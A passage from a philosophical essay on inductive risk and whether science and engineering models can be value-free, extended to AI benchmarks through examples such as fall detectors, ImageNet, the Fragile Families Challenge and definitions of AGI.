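The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He gave the example of a polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that it doesn't than a vet inoculating a monkey, so no single verdict on the vaccine can serve them both, but both can use a probability. If the doctor requires 99.9 per cent and the vet 95 per cent, and scientists report 99 per cent, the vet can go ahead while the doctor waits.

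Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and she may have accepted it on too little evidence. Jeffrey's defenders can say that an ideal reasoner is never uncertain about her own probabilities, but real scientists often are. Steel adds that scientists seldom have precise degrees of belief, so they have to decide how to represent the ones they have. For instance, they may represent flood heights with a standard bell curve, which makes extreme heights very improbable. If that choice is wrong, people downstream will suffer.

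MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment in a different way. Philosophers tend to state the argument from inductive risk in terms of statistical tests, which calculate how probable the data would be if a chemical had no effect. MacGillivray considers this a poor description of what risk assessors do and a poor guide to what they should do. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that the criticism works against some versions of the argument, but reply that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The fall detector example supports their reply, because the rule for when the alarm should sound involves no significance test but still depends on how bad a missed fall is.

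Jeffrey's proposal also has a practical limit in engineering. A fall detector that registers a 10 per cent chance of a fall at three in the morning has to sound an alarm or stay silent. It could send the figure to a call centre, but then somebody would have to write a rule for when staff should visit.

The philosopher Isaac Levi granted in 1960 that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that accepting a claim is the same as acting on it. A toxicologist may believe that a chemical is harmless and still refuse to put it in baby food. On Levi's view, she can decide how much evidence her belief requires by weighing her wish to avoid error against her wish to learn something, without considering the harm an error could cause. Heather Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, counts Levi among the philosophers who came to treat science as a fairly isolated activity, with little concern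 for its effects. This criticism is strongest where experts advise the public, because people will act on a published statement that a chemical is harmless whether or not its author meant it as advice. Levi's distinction makes good sense in cosmology, but in engineering it separates believing that a model is right from installing it in a device, and only the belief could be value-free.

Gregor Betz, a more recent defender of the value-free ideal, recommends hedging. Scientists who can't establish that warming will be 3 °C may be able to establish that 3 °C is possible, or that warming will fall within some range. If they weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, they no longer have to ask how bad it would be to be wrong. Betz defends the ideal partly to protect democratic institutions and personal autonomy from experts who build their own values into their findings.

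Climate scientists already report findings in hedged terms, which dampens the effect of whatever values went into their models. *Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, reports many findings in nine standard phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". In one emissions scenario, 79 per cent of model projections showed more than 2 °C of warming by 2100, and the panel called this "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50 per cent. In two other scenarios, every projection showed more than 2 °C, but the panel said only "likely", meaning above 66 per cent. If a few models had been slightly different, the wording would probably have stayed the same.

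Hedging still requires judgment. The panel evidently doubted that agreement among its models was proof, and someone had to decide how much doubt to add. Another philosopher, Katie Steele, has pointed out that scientists have to choose one of the available phrases even when none matches their beliefs, and she thinks they can't do that without a value judgment. A hedge can also be too wide to be useful. A toxicologist who reports only that the safe dose is between 0.05 and 5 mg leaves the value judgment to a shopper who is much less able to make it.

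### Fixing the values in advance

Diekmann and Peterson raise a related objection in the last footnote of their paper. Suppose someone settles all the value questions before the modelling starts. For a reference dose, officials could define what counts as safe, list the uncertainties to cover and set the size of each safety factor. Toxicologists would then only have to measure the highest dose at which animals show no harm and divide it by the safety factors, which they could do without consulting anyone's values.

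Diekmann and Peterson answer that this redefines the word "model". They argue that definitions and assumptions are a fundamental part of every model, and that without them we have only formulas, algorithms and calculations. They may be right about the word, but the objector can accept their definition and still say that officials should write one part of a model and engineers should work out the other from the facts. That proposal is about who should make the value judgments, so a definition can't refute it.

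Wendy Parker develops a version of this proposal in detail. In her example, regional planners want to know how hot future summers will be, because they worry that some housing plans would lead to deaths from heat. The planners and a group of climate scientists agree on a brief under which the scientists will estimate how often hot days, heatwaves and runs of hot nights will occur. If the scientists must risk either overestimating or underestimating, they will risk overestimating. If they can't make every estimate accurate, they will prioritize hot nights, because most heat deaths happen when people can't cool down at night. A different team could follow this brief without knowing why anyone wanted it. Parker thinks her approach respects the letter of the value-free ideal, but she admits that it will dismay people who wanted values to make no difference to how scientists pursue a question.

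Nobody can write the whole brief in advance, and this is a better reply to the objection than the one in the footnote. The wind power engineers in Sterrett's example found a better target only while they were modelling, and the makers of a fall detector may not learn that patients take it off until they run a trial. Parker sensibly allows people to revise the brief as the work goes on. But then the engineers have to notice when a technical problem has turned into a question about values, so that they can take it back to the planners, and an engineer who had trained herself to ignore values would not be good at this.

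The objection does not refute the conclusion of the four-step argument. Safety factors shape the reference dose no matter who chooses them, and they ought to reflect how much we care about safety.

### Keeping wishes out of the evidence

People who defend the value-free ideal often worry more about wishful thinking than about safety factors. If values may shape a model, a manufacturer might treat the profit it would make from a working fall detector as a reason to conclude that its detector works. Diekmann and Peterson offer no rule against this kind of reasoning.

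Douglas (2009), in the book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, distinguishes two roles that values can play. A value plays a *direct* role when it is itself a reason for a choice. It plays an *indirect* role when it helps someone decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of being wrong. Douglas permits direct roles in decisions such as which problem to study or which experiments are too cruel to perform. When scientists assess a hypothesis, values may play only an indirect role, and must never serve as evidence or override it. She has a practical reason for this restriction, which is that people who want clean air need reliable information about which pollutants harm them, and a policy based on wishes will fail by its own standards.

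She extends the indirect role to choices of method, under three conditions: nobody knows which method would be most accurate, the methods tend to err in different directions, and some errors would foreseeably be especially bad. The doubtful tissue samples in the dioxin experiments meet all three, so a pathologist may count them as malignant because she thinks it is worse to miss a carcinogen than to restrict a harmless chemical, but she may not do the same with a plainly benign tumour.

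In engineering, this distinction helps to separate two things that Diekmann and Peterson conflate. Wellbeing can be a direct reason to choose one threshold for the fall detector over another. But how many falls the detector catches at that threshold is a matter of fact, and the engineer's hopes for her patients are not evidence about it. The same engineer may have to let values decide the threshold and ignore them when she reads the trial results.

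The distinction leaves open whose values should play the indirect role. A manufacturer could demand overwhelming evidence before it admits that its detector misses falls, because a mistaken recall would be expensive. It would be using its values only to set a standard of evidence, which is permitted, but patients would still get hurt. Steel, both alone and with Whyte, defends a useful additional requirement that a test of a claim must be likely to give a negative result if the claim is false. A manufacturer that tested its detector only on hard falls would fail this requirement, whatever its motives.

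Douglas (2023), in *The importance of values for science*, argues that social and ethical values, in their proper roles, give the public reasons to trust science. This is plausible for engineers too. Most passengers would rather fly in an aircraft whose designers worried about crashes than in one whose designers did not. But such values give the public reason to trust engineers only when the public shares them and can find out what they are.

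### Adequate for what?

The philosophers of science Greg Lusk and Kevin Elliott think participants in the debate have gone wrong by asking how values can influence the assessment of a hypothesis before asking what the assessment is for. If the only goal were to find out whether the hypothesis is true, only signs of its truth would be relevant. Anyone who rejects the value-free ideal is therefore committed to some further goal, and Lusk and Elliott want to state it openly.

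They borrow Parker's definition for models. A model is *adequate for a purpose* if people who use it in a given type of circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose. The circumstances include the users, their method, the background conditions, and what the model has to represent. A fall detector with excellent sensors is inadequate for getting help to patients if they find it too uncomfortable to wear.

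Modellers who advised the Dutch government on the Rhine delta worked in much this way. The government wanted to compare ways of adapting to climate change, and some early measures would rule out later ones. The modellers needed to run many simulations, so they chose a model that was quick to calculate. They accepted the resulting inaccuracy as long as it was too small to affect the decision.

Lusk and Elliott extend the definition from models to hypotheses. Jeffrey had complained that the same hypothesis about a vaccine would have to be both accepted and rejected, depending on the patient. They answer that the claim's adequacy for inoculating children is one hypothesis and its adequacy for inoculating monkeys is another, so a scientist can accept one and reject the other without contradiction. They would also drop the question of whether values may override accuracy. To be adequate, a method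 for assessing chemicals has to be both accurate enough and fast enough.

This describes engineering better than the language of priority does, and it gives some protection against wishful thinking, because whether people are likely to achieve a purpose with a model is a question of fact. But it doesn't settle many disputes on its own. Inductive risk still affects what counts as "very likely", since we would demand a higher probability of success from a seat-belt buckle than from a belt buckle. If two methods are both adequate, but one is faster and the other more accurate, somebody still has to decide which combination of speed and accuracy serves the purpose better. People may also disagree about the purpose itself. A detector could be adequate for keeping down a care provider's costs but inadequate for the patient wearing it.

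### Old priorities in new evidence

All these proposals assume that people can identify the value judgments in a model, if only to hand them to someone else. Parker and Winsberg argue that in some fields this is often impossible. Their target is the view that scientists can follow Jeffrey's advice by using Bayes' rule, which determines how the probability of a hypothesis *H* should change when someone obtains new evidence *e*. If *B* is everything she already knew, the rule is

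*p*(*H* | *e* & *B*) = *p*(*H* | *B*) × *p*(*e* | *H* & *B*) / *p*(*e* | *B*).

No term in this formula refers to anyone's values. But scientists studying a river or the atmosphere cannot calculate with everything they know. They leave some of their knowledge out and replace some of it with a computer model, so they work with a substitute, *B*′, which differs from *B* wherever the model simplifies. The model's builders chose which simplifications to tolerate based on what they most wanted to get right. Weather forecasters care more about rain and surface temperature than about the exact wind speed high above the ground, because surface conditions can cause people hardship.

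Suppose forecasters give a flood a 20 per cent chance, and then a gauge records heavy rain upstream. In one model, this reading is four times as likely if a flood is coming as if one is not, so Bayes' rule raises the chance of a flood to 50 per cent. In another model, whose builders worked harder on droughts, the reading is only twice as likely, and the chance rises to 33 per cent. The starting probability and the gauge reading are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the two groups of modellers thought important, perhaps many years ago.

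Modellers often can't correct for this as an ideal reasoner would, because they build complex models in layers. Someone represents one process crudely because it doesn't matter much at the time. Later, someone else represents another process in a way that happens to compensate for the resulting errors. Ten years on, the priorities have changed, but the crude part stays because improving it might leave the other errors uncompensated and make the forecasts worse. By then nobody may know what all the simplifications are, let alone how they affect the results. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either, because their builders may have had the same priorities and so introduced the same distortions.

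Parker and Winsberg don't regard this as wishful thinking. Prioritizing rainfall in Germany doesn't make a German weather agency's model predict more or less rain in Hamburg. The harm is that some people get better information than others. People in some African countries may get less warning of floods and droughts if they have to rely on global forecasts from Europe and North America and no forecasters there prioritize African rainfall. Similarly, an ecosystem model that lumps several species together can't show what a policy would do to any one of them, even if some people depend on that species for food.

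This finding is a problem for nearly every position in the debate. Jeffrey's scientists can't report value-free probabilities if they can't remove the influence of old priorities, and officials who write a careful specification today can't control what went into the model years ago. Douglas's rule requires modellers to foresee which errors a choice will produce, which is difficult when later layers of the model may undo or reverse the choice's effects. The finding supports Diekmann and Peterson less than one might expect, because Parker and Winsberg show that values do affect the evidence but leave open whether they should. At most, it implies that there is no point in demanding that modellers do something they can't.

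The problem is also worst for large, old, non-linear models. A fall detector has only a few thresholds, and its makers could list them all, but they could still be relying on a sensor library written with athletes in mind.

### Deciding without accepting a hypothesis

The economist Charles Manski, who studies public policy, argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that philosophers have wrongly assumed that scientists must either accept or reject a hypothesis. When the evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision-maker can keep them all and choose an action that does reasonably well whichever is true. Manski thinks philosophers of science have overlooked this option. That is unfair to Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, although Jeffrey's method needs probabilities and Manski's can do without them.

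Economists use the term *partial identification* when the data and the assumptions narrow an answer to a range but not to a single figure. Missing data can cause this. Suppose a trial of a new fall detector has records for 80 of every 100 falls, and the detector caught 72 of those 80. Nobody knows what happened in the other 20, perhaps because the patients had stopped sending in their data. Many researchers would assume that the missing falls resemble the recorded ones and report a success rate of 90 per cent. Without that assumption, they can conclude only that the detector catches between 72 and 92 of every 100 falls. A larger trial wouldn't narrow the range if the same share of records went missing.

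Suppose a health service must choose between this detector and an older one that catches between 78 and 80 of every 100 falls. A planner who wants the best worst case will choose the old one, because it catches at least 78 falls, while the new one may catch only 72. Manski prefers *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. The new detector's largest possible regret is 80 − 72 = 8 falls per 100, and the old one's is 92 − 78 = 14, so under this rule the planner should pick the new one. If she can give different patients different detectors, she can reduce the largest possible regret to about 5 by giving the new one to about 64 per cent of them.

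Manski proposes regret as a measure of inductive risk because, when a decision rests on sample data, it equals the probability of making the wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. Conventional drug trials don't account for the loss. Researchers typically allow a 5 per cent chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of rejecting one that is better. The theory of hypothesis testing gives doctors no reason to treat the two errors so differently. Manski and two colleagues have also applied minimax regret to climate policy, treating every credible climate model as possibly correct instead of averaging the models.

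This method makes the value judgments visible. Someone has to decide how bad each outcome is, and economists generally hold that society should do so. The choice of rule also matters, as the two detectors show, and a cautious planner could reasonably reject minimax regret. Deciding which possibilities are credible enough to include is harder. The risk analysts at Fukushima considered no earthquake above magnitude 7.8, and applying minimax regret to that list would not have led them to build a higher wall.

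## Does the argument carry over to AI benchmarks?

The people who build a benchmark make many of the same choices as the people who build an engineering model. Take the benchmark made of medical examination questions, and suppose that a hospital uses it to choose an AI system to advise its patients. The four places where Diekmann and Peterson found values in engineering models all have counterparts here:

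| In an engineering model | In a benchmark | In the hospital's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Which properties to represent | Which tasks to include | Diagnosing an illness, but perhaps not calming a frightened patient |
| Which assumptions to make | Which data and reference answers to use | Examination questions resemble patients' questions, and the answer key is right |
| Where to set a threshold | Where to set the pass mark | The hospital considers only systems that get 90 per cent right |
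| Which model to use | Which benchmark to use | Examination questions or recorded conversations with patients |

A benchmark that leaves out the frightened patient is like a map that leaves out wetlands. Its builder may have nothing against comforting people, but a hospital that relies on the ranking won't learn how well the systems do it. The pass mark involves the same kind of trade-off as the fall detector's threshold. Raising it excludes more systems that would have harmed patients, but also more that would have helped them.

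The four-step argument seems to carry over too. People build benchmarks with goals in mind, and some of these goals are non-epistemic. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces modern benchmarks back to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, which at first used them to decide what to fund. In 1966 two researchers funded by DARPA gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of an artificial visual system. Promises like this came to little, and DARPA needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it began to set researchers well-defined problems with public data, and to score their programs on data they hadn't seen.

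The weak point is again step 3. An official who only wants to know which program misreads the fewest digits is in the same position as the parents buying a bath thermometer, and needs only an accurate count of errors. The hospital needs more. Suppose one system answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly but misses five emergencies, while another answers 900 correctly and misses none. The first scores higher if every question is worth one mark, but the hospital should probably buy the second. A builder who never thought about patients' safety would have given the hospital the wrong metric.

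### Where the analogy is weak

Developers can change an AI system in response to a benchmark, whereas modelling a river doesn't change its course. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares this to coaching pupils for an examination, and adds that developers can train AI systems on data similar to public benchmarks. A high score may then show only that a system is used to the test's format, when the hospital wanted to find out whether it has medical knowledge. Evaluators may therefore need to keep test data secret from developers, a precaution that river models don't require.

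Benchmarks also rank competitors. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on evaluations such as ARC-AGI, a benchmark made of visual puzzles. The census is the only one of the four engineering cases that comes close, because regions gained or lost money depending on how statisticians corrected it. Fairness between competitors is therefore one of the values at stake, and the people who build the benchmarks may not be impartial. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticizes the fact that the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems are often the ones who build them and profit from their use. However, a ranking is in one respect less demanding than an engineer's estimate, such as a reference dose, because the order can be right even if every score is ten points too high.

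The ranking then affects what developers build next. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which one kind of system does well on a popular benchmark, developers put more work into systems of that kind, and its lead grows. Engineers similarly spent years improving wind turbines by the standard of the single turbine, so the difference between the two cases is one of degree. Still, while the maker of a fall detector has to consider the patients who will wear it, the builder of an influential benchmark also has to consider how her choice of what to reward will affect which AI systems exist in a few years.

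All three of these differences give values a larger role, but a fourth makes it harder to say which values are the right ones. Diekmann and Peterson's argument starts from the goal of a model, and a fall detector has a fairly clear one, whereas a benchmark is more likely to be used for several different purposes. People use AI safety benchmarks to make decisions, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists as a known problem that people sometimes use benchmarks in ways contrary to their published purposes. If a hospital, a funding agency and an advertiser all use the same medical benchmark, no single way of weighing its errors will suit all of them.

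### Intelligence as a thick concept

Engineers can usually say what they are trying to detect. Everyone agrees on what a fall is, at least in clear cases, so a trial can compare a fall detector's alarms with actual falls. It is much harder to say what a benchmark of reasoning or intelligence should measure, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that nobody can do so without relying on values.

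Their reason is that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and praises. When we call someone open-minded, we describe how she responds to new evidence and also approve of it. Health is another example. The World Health Organization defines it as "complete physical, mental, and social well-being", so anyone who measures a population's health needs some view of what it is to live well. Similarly, we can learn what people are able to do by observing them, but not which of their abilities deserve to be called intelligence.

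Psychologists who study IQ have tried to avoid this problem. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman estimated a hidden factor, *g*, that accounts for what the scores have in common. Some researchers would now study *g* instead of intelligence, because the boundaries of *g* are set statistically. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, who draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on IQ, reply that *g* helps only at the most general level. Researchers also study families of abilities, such as working memory, and they disagree about how many families there are, partly because the answer depends on which tests they give. Some have long worried that *g* itself varies with the choice of tests.

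A test's purpose also affects its content. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. Psychologists defend the validity of IQ tests partly by showing that scores predict education, occupation and health. They look at these outcomes because people care about them.

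Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find the same structure in AI benchmarks. Benchmark builders choose standard tasks from an endless supply, score performance numerically, and sometimes weight the results to get an overall ranking. They also have to decide which performance outside the test the scores should predict. In both fields a test can help bring about the results it predicts, as when pupils with low scores get fewer resources and then do worse on later tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that a value-neutral benchmark is "neither possible nor desirable".

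Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a test for AI that closely resembles an IQ test. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt the tests that psychologists use on people and divide them into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and speed. Each area counts for 10 per cent of the score. They leave out physical skills and specialised know-how with economic value. GPT-5, then new, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories.

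The ten areas come from an established theory of human abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore can't pass by excelling only in a few convenient areas, although adapting the tests to machines and weighting them still took discretion. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, and that this is a different kind of failure from being slow.

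Researchers also have to choose which people to compare the machine with. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also base their framework on human cognitive abilities, but they compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults. A system could beat the typical adult and still fall short of the well-educated one. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) find that other definitions of AGI differ in what they treat as worth doing. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", whereas a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee.

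The thick-concept argument works well for benchmarks of intelligence, reasoning or helpfulness, because these are words of praise. It works less well for a benchmark of reading handwritten digits. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think every ranking evaluates, since it counts some systems as more successful than others. But we don't always approve of success at a task. If researchers tested how well AI systems could plan a burglary, the top score would be worrying. Values explain why somebody would want such a test, but defenders of the value-free ideal have always let values guide the choice of what to study.

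Their argument about validity is harder to answer, because deciding what a score must predict before we trust it is part of assessing the evidence. Still, their position is milder than the slogan, since they hold that researchers should use only epistemic values to evaluate the research once people have settled the background questions about tasks, validity and feedback loops. This is close to Parker's proposal for the climate scientists, who followed a brief that reflected the planners' values and otherwise did ordinary science.

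### From a score to a claim

Researchers who test something they can't observe directly, such as reasoning, need construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, describes the steps involved. Researchers start with a phenomenon, find a task that is supposed to require it, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. If any step is weak, a high score can be irrelevant or misleading. One common check is whether tests of the same ability agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows this check from the social sciences.

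Freiesleben and Zezulka also treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, much like psychological tests, and argue that a score supports a wider claim only together with added assumptions. They write this as

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M* is the measurement, *A* the assumptions and *I* the claim that someone infers from them.

The most modest claim of this kind is that a system will do about as well on new questions like the ones in the test. To support it, researchers score the system on data they have held back from training. If the test has *n* questions *xᵢ* with reference answers *yᵢ*, the system *f* has an *empirical error* of

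*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *ℓ* is the penalty for each answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, this is simply the share of questions that the system got wrong. Researchers use it to estimate the *expected error*, the average penalty over the whole population of such questions. The estimate is sound if three conditions hold: the test data are independent of the system, so that nobody has trained it on them; the questions are independent random draws from one population; and there are enough of them. If a system gets 10 per cent of 1,000 questions wrong, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 2 percentage points either way. With 100 questions it is about 6.

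The hospital wants to infer much more than this, because patients don't talk like examination papers. For larger claims Freiesleben and Zezulka take over a procedure from educational and psychological testing:

1. Define the claim that the score is meant to support.
2. Specify the conditions under which the claim would follow from the score.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the claim to fit the evidence, and then check it again.

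They apply it to ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and many people took this as progress on image classification in general. But when other researchers recreated the test with new photographs, the programs did about 11 to 14 per cent worse. The metric was also odd, because a program could make five guesses and succeeded if one matched the label. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as a success. A program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would fail, even if the picture showed a dog on a street.

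The ranking of the programs hardly changed on the new photographs, however, and it also held up well on other collections of images. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the claim to one about rankings, which they think is enough for tracking progress in the field. The hospital would also have to know how often a system gives bad advice, because even the best of several systems may do so too often.

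### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 sociologists used a benchmark, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone can predict the course of a young person's life. It used data on more than 4,200 American families, whom interviewers had visited six times over 15 years. Researchers submitted 160 statistical models, some conventional and others based on machine learning, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

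All of them did badly. On the organisers' scale, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.23 means the squared errors were 23 per cent smaller than from guessing the average, so the typical error shrank by only about 12 per cent. The organisers squared the errors so that large ones would count for more, because they were interested in families whose lives had turned out unexpectedly.

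The poor predictions would show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, to come close to the best possible prediction, and if the survey recorded what matters. Both conditions are doubtful. There were 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, and found, for instance, that one girl with better grades than predicted had a strong network of support outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered. The result also may not hold for other groups, because the families were poorer than average and 15 is a volatile age. In another study, of people in their forties, predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the narrower claim that predictions will probably be poor with the data usually available,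 especially for young and marginalised people.

To decide how much evidence we should demand before accepting even that, they turn to Rudner, because the two possible mistakes do different harm. If officials wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, they may give up forecasts that would have made their policies more effective and consistent. If they wrongly conclude that life outcomes are easy to predict, they will expect too much of algorithms, misspend public money and harm people they wanted to help. Suppose that relying on bad forecasts is three times as bad as giving up good ones. By the rule for the batch of drugs, officials should rely on the forecasts only if they are more than 75 per cent sure that the forecasts work. The challenge provides evidence about how likely the forecasts are to work, but it can't establish how much worse one mistake is than the other.

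Freiesleben and Zezulka think officials should treat the results as an important caution, given the careful design of the challenge and the balance of costs and benefits. That seems right, although they don't say how they weighed the costs. The case also shows that values enter their formula when someone has to decide whether the evidence for *A* is good enough. Values have no bearing on whether *I* follows from *M* and *A*, which is a question of logic.

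### Can facts fill the gap?

Some philosophers argue more directly that values are unavoidable. Any finite set of data fits many general rules, a problem known as *underdetermination*. Gabbrielle Johnson argues that machine learning algorithms therefore need assumptions that go beyond the data, and that nobody can cleanly separate the epistemic ones from social and political values. Ravit Dotan reaches a similar conclusion from the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations. She argues that we can't choose an algorithm on accuracy alone, so other values are natural candidates to guide the choice.

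Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks these arguments reach their conclusion too quickly, because the missing assumptions can be beliefs about the facts. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. They designed it around the fact that a 7 is still a 7 when it moves slightly to the left, and that a way of detecting strokes in one part of an image will probably work in another. This was an epistemic reason for the design, and it didn't depend on their social values. A critic could reply that nothing ultimately justifies such assumptions, since David Hume argued that nothing justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones. But if Hume was right, social values can't justify them either.

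Sterkenburg still thinks values play a role once people build real systems. LeCun's team trained its network to reduce squared errors instead of the number of misread digits, because the training method needs a smooth function and a count of mistakes isn't smooth. Accuracy didn't require this particular choice, and convenience helped settle it. Sterkenburg leaves open whether we should class convenience with ethical and social values.

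His argument gives benchmark builders less support than it might seem to. It concerns the learning algorithm, and to isolate that he sets aside the choice of data, the measure of error and the decision that a trained system is good enough. A benchmark and its pass mark consist almost entirely of these three choices. He also does not discuss inductive risk, though he notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument for the role of values.

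But his warning against moving too fast does apply to benchmarks. A system that scores 90 per cent on the hospital's test might advise patients well, or it might merely be good at examinations. The hospital could find out which by checking the advice the system gives to patients. The organisers of ImageNet added 90 breeds of dog because they wanted a harder test of fine detail, which is an epistemic reason. *Relative Principals* calls benchmarks "normative artefacts" that encode trade-offs between values such as accuracy and fairness. Many do, but anyone who says that a particular choice encodes a trade-off ought to be able to name it.

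### Reading a score narrowly

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by claiming less. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on a wider population of similar questions. Their employer, the US standards institute NIST, notes that evaluators may not make clear which of the two they are estimating.

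On the first reading, a score is only a count of the answers that matched the key. "This system's answers matched the key on 900 of these 1,000 questions" is true or false whatever anyone values, and it would remain true even if the key were full of mistakes. It resembles the toxicologist's finding that rats showed no harm at 50 mg. Values may have influenced the choice of questions, as they did the choice of chemical, but they don't affect the count, so a score in this sense can be value-free. Generalized accuracy is different, because someone has to decide how large a margin of error is tolerable.

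But hardly anyone wants to know the narrow fact for its own sake. People want to know how much of a chemical they can safely take in, and the hospital will never need those 1,000 answers again. Psychologists have faced a similar problem. In 1923 Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take his worry to be that researchers had set aside most of what the word means in favour of whatever they could measure. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar observation by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Some psychologists had defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoping to find laws that connected it with other things, but they found none and eventually discarded the concept as "not fruitful".

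People also find it hard to stick to the narrow reading. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper, set out to provide a common language for comparing systems, but then argued that the tasks should reflect things people value besides economic output. Hendrycks and colleagues call their measure an "AGI Score" and say that 100 per cent signifies AGI. Readers will naturally take a score of 57 per cent to mean that a system is a little over halfway to AGI, though Hendrycks and colleagues could say that it means only 57 points on these tests with these weights.

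A careful evaluator could still report only the score and leave its interpretation to others, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do with probabilities. Someone at the hospital would then have to judge whether doing well on exam questions predicts good advice, and she would probably know less about the test than the people who built it. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that most people who use a benchmark had no part in making it, so many of the conditions for a valid inference are outside their control. They want the builders to stay in close touch with users and explain their design choices clearly.

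## Who decides which abilities are tested?

A benchmark can't include everything an AI system might do, so its builders have to choose what to test. Suppose the hospital can afford to have doctors check the answers to 200 questions. If it draws these at random from the questions its patients ask, and one patient in 400 describes a heart attack, the sample will probably contain no heart attacks. The hospital could instead choose questions in proportion to the deaths that bad advice would cause, or to the time doctors now spend answering them. Each rule, including random sampling, gives a representative sample of something, and which one the hospital should use depends on what it cares about.

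The choice of questions matters most when people give the score a general name. Once the hospital announces that a system is good at medicine, the hospital's choice of questions is part of the evidence, and someone who would have chosen other questions has a reason to doubt the claim.

### Benchmarks of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that supposedly shows everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" likewise can't cover everything its name implies, because any set of test questions is finite, specific and tied to a context. They don't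 deny that such benchmarks are useful, but they object to treating a high score as progress towards a general ability.

The claims made for early computer benchmarks were more modest. In the 1960s, published reports compared how different machines performed on sample tasks to help customers choose which to buy, and by 1976 the US government was using such tests in its purchasing. A buyer who needed to manage files could check whether the sample tasks resembled her own. Nobody can check a test of general language understanding this way, because there is no particular job to compare it with.

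SuperGLUE, a language benchmark released in 2019, is an example of researchers choosing which abilities to test. Its builders asked their colleagues to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals and kept eight, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. A task had to be too hard for the systems of the time but manageable for most college-educated English speakers, and a computer had to be able to mark it. Each requirement makes practical sense, but together they ruled out medical notes, every language except English, and any writing that a person would have to mark. A system's overall score was its average over the eight tasks. SuperGLUE also included a test for gender bias, but the result didn't count towards the average.

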